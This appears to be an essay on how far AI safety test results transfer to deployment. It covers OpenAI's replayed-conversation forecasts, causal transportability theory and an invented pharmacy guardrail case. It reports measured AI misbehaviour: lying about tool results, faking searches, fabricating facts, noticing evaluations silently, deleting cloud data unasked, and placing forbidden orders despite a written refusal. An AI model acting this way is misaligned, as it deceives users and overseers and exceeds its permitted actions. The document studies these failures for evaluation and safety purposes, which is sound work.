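Kaur argues that safety benchmarks support a definite set of claims, which developers can identify before running the test, though some critics consider benchmarks close to worthless. A developer who gets no harmful answers from 520 independent prompts can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. That result is useful for a common harm and takes no extra work to report.

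The calculation can also start from the company's decision. Suppose the company thinks launching an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and begins with even odds on whether the assistant is safe. It should then launch only if the likelihood ratio is 0.01 or lower. Reaching that ratio when distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 915 clean prompts, which is feasible.

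Comparisons are also more reliable when a company tests its own system before and after a change, because it can keep the prompts, the judge and the number of tries the same. It would still need to check that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. Comparisons between different models can be useful too, if the gap is large. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that Gemma 2 was among the three safest of the 13 models they tested, whichever prompts and scoring method they used (leaving out the method that counted almost everything as unsafe). The rank of a model trained for finance, by contrast, varied by nine places.

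Benchmarks also ranked models similarly on fraud safety, with an average correlation of 0.84, but for privacy the correlation was only 0.29. The company should be cautious even about the fraud result, because rankings for different harms within one benchmark were correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.81. The fraud questions may mostly have measured a general tendency to refuse.

Clean tests become impractical as evidence when harms are rare. Under the same costs and starting odds, the company would need 92,097 clean prompts to tell a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.005%. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence in such cases. Inspection would suit the payment check in Uchibeke's study, because the company can read the rule that compares each recipient with an approved list and confirm that every payment passes through it. This would justify more confidence than any practical number of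 clean prompts, but only about payments to recipients who aren't on the list. A fraudster could still trick the assistant into paying someone who is.

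## Forecasting a deployment from replayed conversations

Prompts in safety tests often differ from real requests, and models may recognise them as tests. Testing with real conversations should reduce both problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release, and then compared the forecasts with its actual behaviour. That comparison is an unusually direct check on whether a test result carries over to a deployment.

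The method relies on the tested cases being a fair sample of future cases, and doesn't require anyone to know why a model misbehaves. Counting successes is a reasonable guide under the same condition.

### How the method works

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
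3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds they want to track to their list, then freeze a grading model's instructions for every kind. The grader checks each reply, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

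Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the rest concerned deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first version before the model's release in March 2026 and revised it in April, after making the simulation more realistic but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models after those deployments had ended.

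### Direction and size

A developer deciding whether to launch a model wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI already had a test for this, which used difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved and covered nine of the 20 categories of misbehaviour. When the real rate in one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

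The comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10.

These figures also cover only changes that turned out to be large, and a developer can't know beforehand which ones will be. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts were right in 16. Before a launch, it's more useful to know how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. According to the published rates for the nine categories, it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of them.

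The forecasts were also fairly close to the real rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7. Over 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

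### The forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, and it didn't. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

–[K ln p + (N – K) ln(1 – p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

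The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | "No change" forecast | Simulation's forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. A developer who assumed no change would have missed this increase. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they actually rose.

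The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories determine the average. The simulation would have won if fabricated facts had been left out, and lost by much more if lying about tools had been left out, so the result is poor evidence that either method is better in general. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where they barely changed. It adds errors of its own, which matter most when the old rate was already a good forecast.

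The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts, both in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected a mistake in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory. The simulation's original forecasts, made before the release, had a smaller advantage that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

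### Different conversations or a different environment?

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common in real use as the simulation had predicted. An error this large could cause a developer to miss a serious problem.

Such an error has two possible sources. People may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one, or the test environment may differ from the real product. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 in the test environment. Let F be the forecast made from GPT-5.2's conversations, M the rate in this second replay and A the actual rate. Then

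F/A = (F/M) × (M/A).

F and M come from the same model in the same environment, so F/M reflects only the change in conversations. M and A come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so M/A reflects the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error.

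Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was test software that sampled the model's replies differently from the real product. In the terms used for guardrails, the test environment probably lacked a support factor that the misbehaviour needed. A company can copy its model, prompts and users' messages into a test and still get the wrong answer because of a difference that nobody thought important.

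The researchers say they have since fixed the sampling software. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document published with the model), OpenAI reports that the environment alone still produced a median error of a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.5, and that several errors were too large to be noise. Partly for this reason, OpenAI now forecasts changes by simulating both the old and the new model and comparing the results. This cancels errors common to both models, but not errors that affect only one.

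The conversations had a small effect, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product with many of the same users, so this doesn't show that a change of users is generally harmless. Even with this overlap, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a deployment than between one deployment and the next, though OpenAI also updated system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which should reduce the error from this drift.

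### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test underestimate how often the model misbehaves in use.

Williams and colleagues had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9–100% of those from conventional tests. Its reasoning showed that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

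This measures what a model can recognise when someone asks it to look. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning from the conversations for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 62–76% of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. On all three of their measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

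Replaying real conversations evidently removes most signs that the model is being tested, but that isn't enough to make a forecast accurate, as the error on calculator hacking shows. Replaying may also be less effective at hiding the test from newer models or from agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time in simulated coding tasks. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original tasks, which several models had carried out.

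OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which another model often couldn't tell simulated work from real work. But that test shows how realistic the simulation looked to the other model, not how often Astra suspected it was being tested. OpenAI also found almost the same rate of metagaming in simulated and real coding work, which is better evidence for the simulation.

All these searches depend on the model writing its suspicions down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a low rate could mean a model doesn't notice the test, or that it notices without saying so. This matters more for Astra, which can do more reasoning than earlier models without writing it down.

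### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the new model may call a tool that the old one didn't, and someone then has to supply the result. Letting an untested model use the real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model four things:

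- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a judging model pairs of real and simulated work and asked which was real. It chose the simulated work 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, it chose the simulated work about 42% of the time, so the simulation was slightly easier to recognise.

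Replayed conversations can look real and still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour. To check this, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, and the rates were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI later used the method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. In the simulation, Sol took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 had. When OpenAI monitored Sol's real work, it saw increases of similar size. This result is encouraging, but the simulation wasn't quite a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of Sol.

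The Astra simulation compared Astra and Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance if the flags are independent. But Astra received more flags for credential searches than Sol did. A company whose assistant can look up accounts might care more about that increase than about the lower total.

The comparison between Sol and Astra is much more informative than the rates themselves. Sol's severe flags came to 0.135% of tasks in this simulation, while Transformer reports a rate of about 0.25% in the earlier one. That drop is almost as large, proportionally, as the difference between Sol and Astra within a single simulation. OpenAI had changed the categories of misbehaviour it tracked, and it warns that its severity ratings aren't directly comparable from one system card to the next.

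### Public conversations

Outsiders without access to private ChatGPT conversations can replay public ones instead. WildChat contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models to forecast how often each model would misbehave. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When two models were compared in a given category of misbehavior, the forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

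The conversations differ much more here than between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, yet the loss of accuracy was still moderate on average. However, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found far larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user.

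They report that these errors are about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight are the agent-related kinds. The direction of the difference is probably more reliable than its size.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing what the model was unsure of.

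Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure how well a model behaves in general. An OpenAI model did the grading, but replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order.

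### Where the method can be used

The main study includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out Enterprise customers, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People who plan to misuse ChatGPT may well prefer temporary chats, so the sample could underrepresent deliberate misuse.

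Some harms are also too rare to appear in a practical sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and says red-teaming is still necessary.

The audit for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour is a useful addition for the more common kinds. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But the researchers ran that audit after the release, and finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others it would catch. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

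The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured in deployment, so its errors can go unnoticed. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both the replayed conversations and the deployment, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half what they should be. Comparing the grader's flags with users' complaints would provide a partial check.

OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models and graded the results with its own models. The researchers were open about the failures, including a copying error whose correction made their method look worse. Still, only a developer with access to private conversations can repeat the main test, and the published follow-ups come from OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. OpenAI later said it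 couldn't fairly check those GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. The GPT-5.4 forecasts therefore remain the best test of the method.

A company that only wants to replace the model in its English chatbot could use this method almost unchanged. It could also measure what a guardrail adds by replaying each conversation twice, once with the guardrail on and once with it off. The GPT-5.5 forecasts of harmful content describe the model without the filters around it. But replaying a single reply would miss what users do next, and someone whose request has been blocked may reword it.

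The company has no suitable conversations to replay for the new assistant. Its old ones contain no payments and are almost all in English, and only a deployment can produce the ones it needs. It could first let its own staff use the assistant with simulated payments, then replay their conversations whenever it changes the model or the guardrail. However, OpenAI treats its simulations of staff use mainly as evidence about internal deployment, because outside customers use the product differently. Staff are also unlikely to try to defraud their employer, so the company would learn more about accidental bad payments than about fraud.

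## Calculating transfer, and the charge of circularity

Even without suitable conversations to replay, the company may be able to calculate part of the answer from results it already has. Here is an invented example. In the company's tests, the guardrail blocked 90% of harmful requests in English and 30% of those in other languages. English made up 90% of the harmful requests to the old chatbot, so the guardrail blocked

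0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

of them overall. Suppose English will make up only 40% of the harmful requests to the new assistant. If the guardrail still blocks the same share in each language group, it will block

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%.

### The transport formula

Whether this calculation is valid depends on how the two deployments differ. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a formal theory of such cases, which they call transportability. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment works in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the result for New York is

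P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P*(z).

x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ means summing over all the groups. do(x) means that somebody sets x, as in an experiment, instead of just observing who gets the treatment. For the guardrail, x is switching it on, y is a harmful request being blocked, and z is the language. Depending on the language, P(y|do(x),z) is 90% or 30%, and P*(z) is 40% or 60%.

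In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) trace this arithmetic to standardization, which demographers have used for about a century. The new part is a way to tell when the arithmetic applies. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a square pointing at every variable whose workings may differ between the two settings. In the guardrail's diagram, arrows run from the guardrail and the language to "blocked", and a square points at the language because the mix of languages may change.

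The most important feature of this diagram is that no square points at "blocked". This assumes that, for each language, the guardrail catches the same share of harmful requests in both deployments. If squares pointed at every variable, we could learn nothing about the deployment here from the experiment there. For diagrams between these extremes, Bareinboim and Pearl provide a procedure that either finds a valid formula or establishes that the diagram's assumptions don't allow one.

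The weights P*(z) must also be the mix of languages among harmful requests, which may differ from the mix among all customers. The guardrail may itself change this mix. If attackers discover that the guardrail is weak outside English and switch languages until only 10% of harmful requests are in English, it will block 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36% of them. Pearl and Bareinboim cover cases where the treatment affects z. The weights must then describe the mix with the treatment in place, which the company can't observe before it launches the assistant.

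#### Choosing the groups

Reweighting can also fail because the groups are too crude. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age in their example with language proficiency, which is related to age but has no effect of its own. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same proficiency may be of very different ages, and so respond differently to the treatment. The Los Angeles result needs no adjustment if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, but it does need adjustment if New Yorkers are older. Data on proficiency, treatment and outcome can't distinguish these cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what.

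The category "other languages" could mislead the company in a similar way. Suppose the guardrail blocks 50% of harmful requests in Spanish and 10% in Yoruba. If the old chatbot received equal numbers of each, the rate for "other languages" was 30%. If nine in ten of the new assistant's non-English harmful requests are in Yoruba, that rate falls to 14% and the overall rate to 44%, although the guardrail performs as before in every language. Separating Spanish from Yoruba solves this problem, provided that the company recorded them separately.

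### When the rates themselves change

Finer groups don't help if the guardrail gets worse within each language. Suppose harmful requests to the new assistant mostly concern payments and sound more innocent than the old requests for malware. The guardrail now blocks 50% of them in English and 20% in other languages, so it blocks 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% overall. The formula still gives 54% because it uses the old rates. The diagram now needs a square pointing at "blocked", and reweighting the languages can't correct the error.

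Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, created both kinds of change in an experiment. They studied gates that act on a model's prediction only when it seems reliable enough, and otherwise abstain. A developer uses a sample of labelled cases to choose the gate's strictness and to certify, for example, that at least 90% of the predictions it acts on are correct. The system in this experiment sorted users' requests by what they wanted, rather than filtering for harm. Some requests were "out of scope" because they fitted none of its categories.

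The researchers first raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. In other runs, they kept the requests the same and turned some of the system's confident correct predictions into errors. The table shows how often the gate was right when it acted and what share of the traffic it acted on.

| Change | Response | Correct when it acted | Share of traffic acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old gate | 75.3% | – |
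| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, knowing the new mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, estimating the new mix | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% change in outcomes | Recalibrate on new labelled cases | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% change in outcomes | Recalibrate on new labelled cases | – | None |

Reweighting corrected for the change in the mix, but the gate then acted on less than half of the traffic. The gate also missed the 90% target when the researchers had to estimate the new mix, as a company usually would have to.

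Reweighting could not correct for the change in outcomes, because it compares how common each kind of input is in the two settings, and here the inputs were the same. New labelled cases helped with the smaller change, but with the larger one the gate abstained on everything, probably because even its most confident predictions were now wrong about a tenth of the time.

The second kind of change is also harder to notice. A company can detect a new mix of languages by looking at its messages, but to detect a fall in accuracy it has to check whether verdicts are right. When Priye and colleagues changed 2.5% of outcomes, their monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

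### The extrapolator's circle

To rely on the 54%, the company has to know that the rates of 90% and 30% still hold in the new assistant. The obvious way to find out is to send the assistant harmful requests in each language and count how many the guardrail blocks. But once the company has these new rates, it can combine them with the new mix of languages to calculate the overall rate without the old results.

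The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Justifying a transfer may require so much knowledge of the new setting that the old result becomes redundant. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that reweighting methods in economics have this problem. Two populations can differ in how common a factor is, in how strongly it alters the effect, or in whether the causal connection exists at all. Reweighting adjusts only for the first difference and assumes the other two are absent.

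Suppose the effect of a measure is b + gW, where W is the level of some other factor. If the measure is smaller classes, for example, W might be teacher quality. Reweighting uses the new place's W but the old place's b and g. In one of Khosrowi's examples, extra teaching makes schooling more effective in one population because pupils get to review the material. In another, classmates stigmatise the pupils who need extra teaching, and their performance suffers. Because g has the opposite sign in the second population, adjusting for the amount of extra teaching would move the prediction in the wrong direction. The most direct way to learn the new g is to vary both schooling and extra teaching there, but that experiment would also measure the effect of schooling, which the reweighting was meant to predict.

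Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that somebody must already know, at least roughly, where the populations may differ. They reply that any careful causal analysis of observational data needs similar knowledge. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the company still needs a way to get the knowledge.

### Checking only part of the chain

Steel answers the charge of circularity with comparative process tracing. As Khosrowi describes it, researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the population they can study. In the new population, they check only the stages where a difference is likely, or a late stage that every effect must pass through. If the cause's influence reaches that late stage, any earlier differences evidently didn't stop it.

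Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species. Species metabolise it differently, so researchers could not tell from the animal results whether it causes cancer in humans. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers could compare parts of the metabolic process in animals and humans, for instance with human cell cultures, without tracing every step in people.

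A company can check its guardrail in much the same way, without inspecting each step separately. If it sends a known harmful message from a test account and the new assistant blocks it, the text must have reached the classifier, the score must have been high enough, and the software must have acted on that score.

Khosrowi doubts that the method will help with most policy decisions. With aflatoxin, people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer, so the task was to explain existing cases. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has tried in the new place. Bed nets treated with insecticide reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but some people use them for fishing instead. Where nobody has handed out nets, there are no statistics on what people do with them. Getting those statistics would require handing some out, which would amount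 to running the trial that the extrapolation was meant to replace.

Khosrowi suggests collecting other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free net. Residents might misjudge their own behaviour or say whatever they think will get them a net, but their answers could still reveal a fishing problem that no existing data would show.

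Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, raises a more basic objection. Steel's method assumes that the stages nobody checks are the same in both populations. If we may assume that, it's trivial that we don't have to check them, and if we may not, the argument is still circular. This seems a little too harsh, because the assumption can have evidence of its own, and Weinberger grants that biologists have plenty of data on how species differ. AI developers have much less comparable data, but experiments on guardrails already suggest checking new languages and agent logs first, since performance often drops there.

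Weinberger also points out that a cause may work through several paths, so checking one may not reveal the total effect. The test message shows that the guardrail can block a request, but not how many users will reword a blocked request and get what they wanted.

### Cheap tests and untestable harms

The circularity matters less when a mitigation is quick and easy to test in the new deployment, because the company loses nothing if the test makes the old result redundant. A company can run a guardrail on test messages before any customer uses the product, whereas a country can't try out a nutrition programme overnight. The company can also learn from replaying old conversations, if suitable ones exist.

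A rough check can use very few requests. Suppose the company wants to know whether the guardrail still blocks 30% of harmful requests in other languages. It sends the guardrail 50 such requests and plans to distrust the old rate if fewer than ten are blocked. If the true rate is still 30%, this test will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 10%, the test will miss the fall about 2% of the time.

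A formal guarantee can require far more labelled cases. Priye and colleagues calculate how many a gate needs for an 80% chance of being certified as correct in at least 90% of its actions. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179 cases that it would act on. If the company wants a separate certificate for each of 50 groups, each group needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, just within the standard, each group needs 13,407, or about 670,000 in total. A company with a mediocre guardrail therefore has the most to gain from old evidence, because it would need so many new cases to prove that the guardrail is good enough in the new deployment.

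Some rare harms are easier to test for than others. Attempted fraud may be rare in the assistant's traffic, but the company can write a thousand fraudulent requests and see how many the guardrail stops. It then has to assume that real fraudsters' requests resemble its own, which is another missing square in the diagram. The company can't write a test for a harm that is rare because it needs an unusual combination of events that nobody has thought of.

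For very grave harms, such as biological attacks, testers can only measure a proxy. The old result isn't redundant, because nobody can directly measure how well the mitigation prevents these harms in the new deployment. Unfortunately, the assumptions needed to transfer that result are often just as hard to check.

Sometimes the company can remove a difference instead of studying it. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, describes how the US government designed its auctions of radio frequencies using the rules that had worked best in laboratory experiments. According to the philosopher Francesco Guala, the laboratory results held up because the organisers built the auctions to resemble the experiments. Reiss notes that this approach suits new institutions, not existing ones, and that some differences will always remain. A company building a new assistant is well placed to use this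 approach. If it tested a program that checks payments against an approved list, it can send every payment in the new assistant through the same program.

### Formula or judgement?

Cartwright's method usually ends in a judgement, while Pearl and Bareinboim's ends in a number or a finding that the assumptions don't allow one.

Weinberger argues that looking for support factors is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. California officials could have used it to foresee their shortage of teachers and classrooms. But if the state had had enough teachers to go ahead, though fewer per pupil than Tennessee, officials could not have learned from the search whether better teaching could make up for the difference.

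Weinberger also finds too little guidance in Cartwright's method on how to choose a more abstract description. One might conclude from the Indian nutrition project that a programme should teach whoever controls the family's food, or that it should teach whoever looks after the child. These principles are about equally abstract and both fit the Indian case, but following them in Bangladesh would mean teaching different people. Choosing between them with Cartwright's method requires local knowledge.

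Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers would rather list what could go wrong than state what would make a transfer valid, because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". The complaint applies to many checklists, but less to Cartwright, whose argument states what has to be true.

The formal method has the opposite weakness. A single square pointing at the outcome can rule out the calculation, however small the difference is. If the company is confident that neither blocking rate has fallen by more than 10 percentage points, for example, it can conclude that the guardrail will block at least 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of harmful requests. This bound is useful, but it depends on a judgement about size that the diagram doesn't contain. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis and accept that further assumptions would allow more transfers.

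The formula also needs a block rate from the old deployment for every group in the new one. The old chatbot handled no payments, so there is no rate for attempts to misdirect them. If these attempts make up 20% of harmful requests and the earlier calculation holds for the rest, the guardrail will block between 43% of harmful requests, if it stops none of the payment attempts, and 63%, if it stops them all. More English test data would hardly narrow this range.

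In practice the methods work best together. Someone has to decide which groups matter and where the squares belong, and Cartwright's questions are a good way to do that. Khosrowi similarly recommends using qualitative evidence to support the assumption that a factor works the same way in both places, then reweighting to estimate the effect. The company can reasonably calculate the effect of a new language mix after a small test in each language. For payments, it has to start by tracing how the guardrail could stop a payment.

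### Starting from the new deployment

Reiss recommends starting with a hypothesis about the target system and asking what evidence would support it. Starting with whether an old result carries over is a mistake, Reiss thinks, because it encourages researchers to establish something about a system that is easy to study and only then look for a way to apply it to the one they care about. Reiss blames this approach on the belief that randomised experiments are always the best evidence.

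Part of the case is a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the best direct study of the target gives to the hypothesis. Let q be the probability that the experiment elsewhere gives to the corresponding claim there, and let r be the reliability of the step from there to here. Reiss says to extrapolate only if

r × q > p.

If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, then q must be above about 0.82.

This rule is too strict, because the company can combine a direct test with the old result. Suppose it begins with even odds that the guardrail will work well enough, and either piece of evidence alone would raise the probability to 70%. If the two are independent, together they would raise it to about 84%. The product r × q also leaves out the possibility that the claim is false in the old deployment but true in the new one.

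Reiss says evidence from elsewhere can also help in other ways. Every known human carcinogen that scientists have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If a substance causes cancer in people, we should therefore expect it to cause cancer in some animal. Finding that it does gives some support to the hypothesis that it causes cancer in people, even if the animals are a poor model of humans. Animal studies can also suggest what to look for in people. Vinyl chloride gave mice and rats a very rare liver cancer, and doctors later found the same cancer in exposed people. The cancer was so rare that the human cases had few other plausible explanations.

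The company's hypothesis might be that the guardrail will stop fraudulent payments in this assistant. A month of staff trials without a fraudulent payment would fit that hypothesis, but the result would be the same if nobody attempted fraud, the model refused every attempt by itself, or the logs missed something. The company can rule out the first explanation by attempting fraud itself, the second by repeating those attempts with the guardrail switched off, and the third by comparing the logs with the simulated bank's records. It will learn much more about payments from these tests than it can from the English chatbot results.

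Reiss's advice is therefore good wherever the company can study the new assistant directly. It's less helpful for harms that are too rare or grave to test for, because p is then low. If the best direct evidence gives the hypothesis a probability of only 0.55, an old result with q = 0.9 and r = 0.7 gives it 0.63, so Reiss's rule favours extrapolating. But the company would still need a reason to believe r is as high as 0.7.

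## A worked case: moving one guardrail

One way to get such a reason is to trace the steps by which the mitigation should prevent harm in the new deployment and ask what evidence supports each one. In an invented case, a company's English chatbot answers consumers' questions. Its model has had refusal training, and in tests its guardrail flagged 96% of openly dangerous requests. A pharmacy now wants to use the same model and guardrail in a Spanish-language assistant that can read patients' medication records and place orders.

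One of the pharmacy's patients, Ana, tells the assistant that she wants to die, and later asks for a large supply of sleeping tablets. Another, Luis, takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and orders ibuprofen for a sore knee. Together the two drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. A reader could see the danger to Ana from her messages alone, but would also need Luis's record to see the danger to him.

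### From the request to the patient

The intended path has five events: a harmful request arrives, the guardrail reads it, the guardrail flags it, the flag stops the order, and the patient comes to no harm. A flag blocked a message in the old chatbot, but here it puts the order on hold until a pharmacist cancels or releases it. The table lists what could help or hinder each of the four steps between these events.

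| Step | Support factors | Likely derailers | Protective conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From arrival to reading | Every message and order passes through the guardrail | A patient sends a photo of a note; Ana's remark about dying is too far back for the guardrail to see | The ordering software rejects orders without a guardrail verdict; the guardrail gets the whole conversation |
| From reading to flagging | The guardrail handles Spanish; the text shows the danger | Regional names for medicines; a danger that appears only in the record | A separate program compares each order with the record |
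| From the flag to a stopped order | The ordering software waits for the verdict; a pharmacist who reads Spanish is on duty | The pharmacist releases orders out of habit; the assistant splits one order into several | Releasing an order requires a written reason; the software adds up each patient's recent orders |
| From the stopped order to an unharmed patient | The patient gets suitable help and has no other supply | Ana has tablets at home; the hold delays a medicine somebody needs | A pharmacist phones the patient the same day |

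Refusal training gives Ana some further protection, since the model may decline to place the order. But models sometimes write a refusal and make the forbidden tool call anyway, so the company should always check whether an order went out.

Hospitals have long experience with warnings that staff can override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians in different health systems overrode 49–96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

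These figures don't mean that 87% of dangerous orders would go through, because many alerts are useless. One medical centre's new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician could override 87% of those 48 and still act on all four that mattered. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss real dangers too.

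The company has the least control over the last step. A Spanish-speaking patient who reads "once a day" on an English label could take eleven tablets, because "once" is the Spanish word for eleven. Holding an order won't help if the tablets are already in the house.

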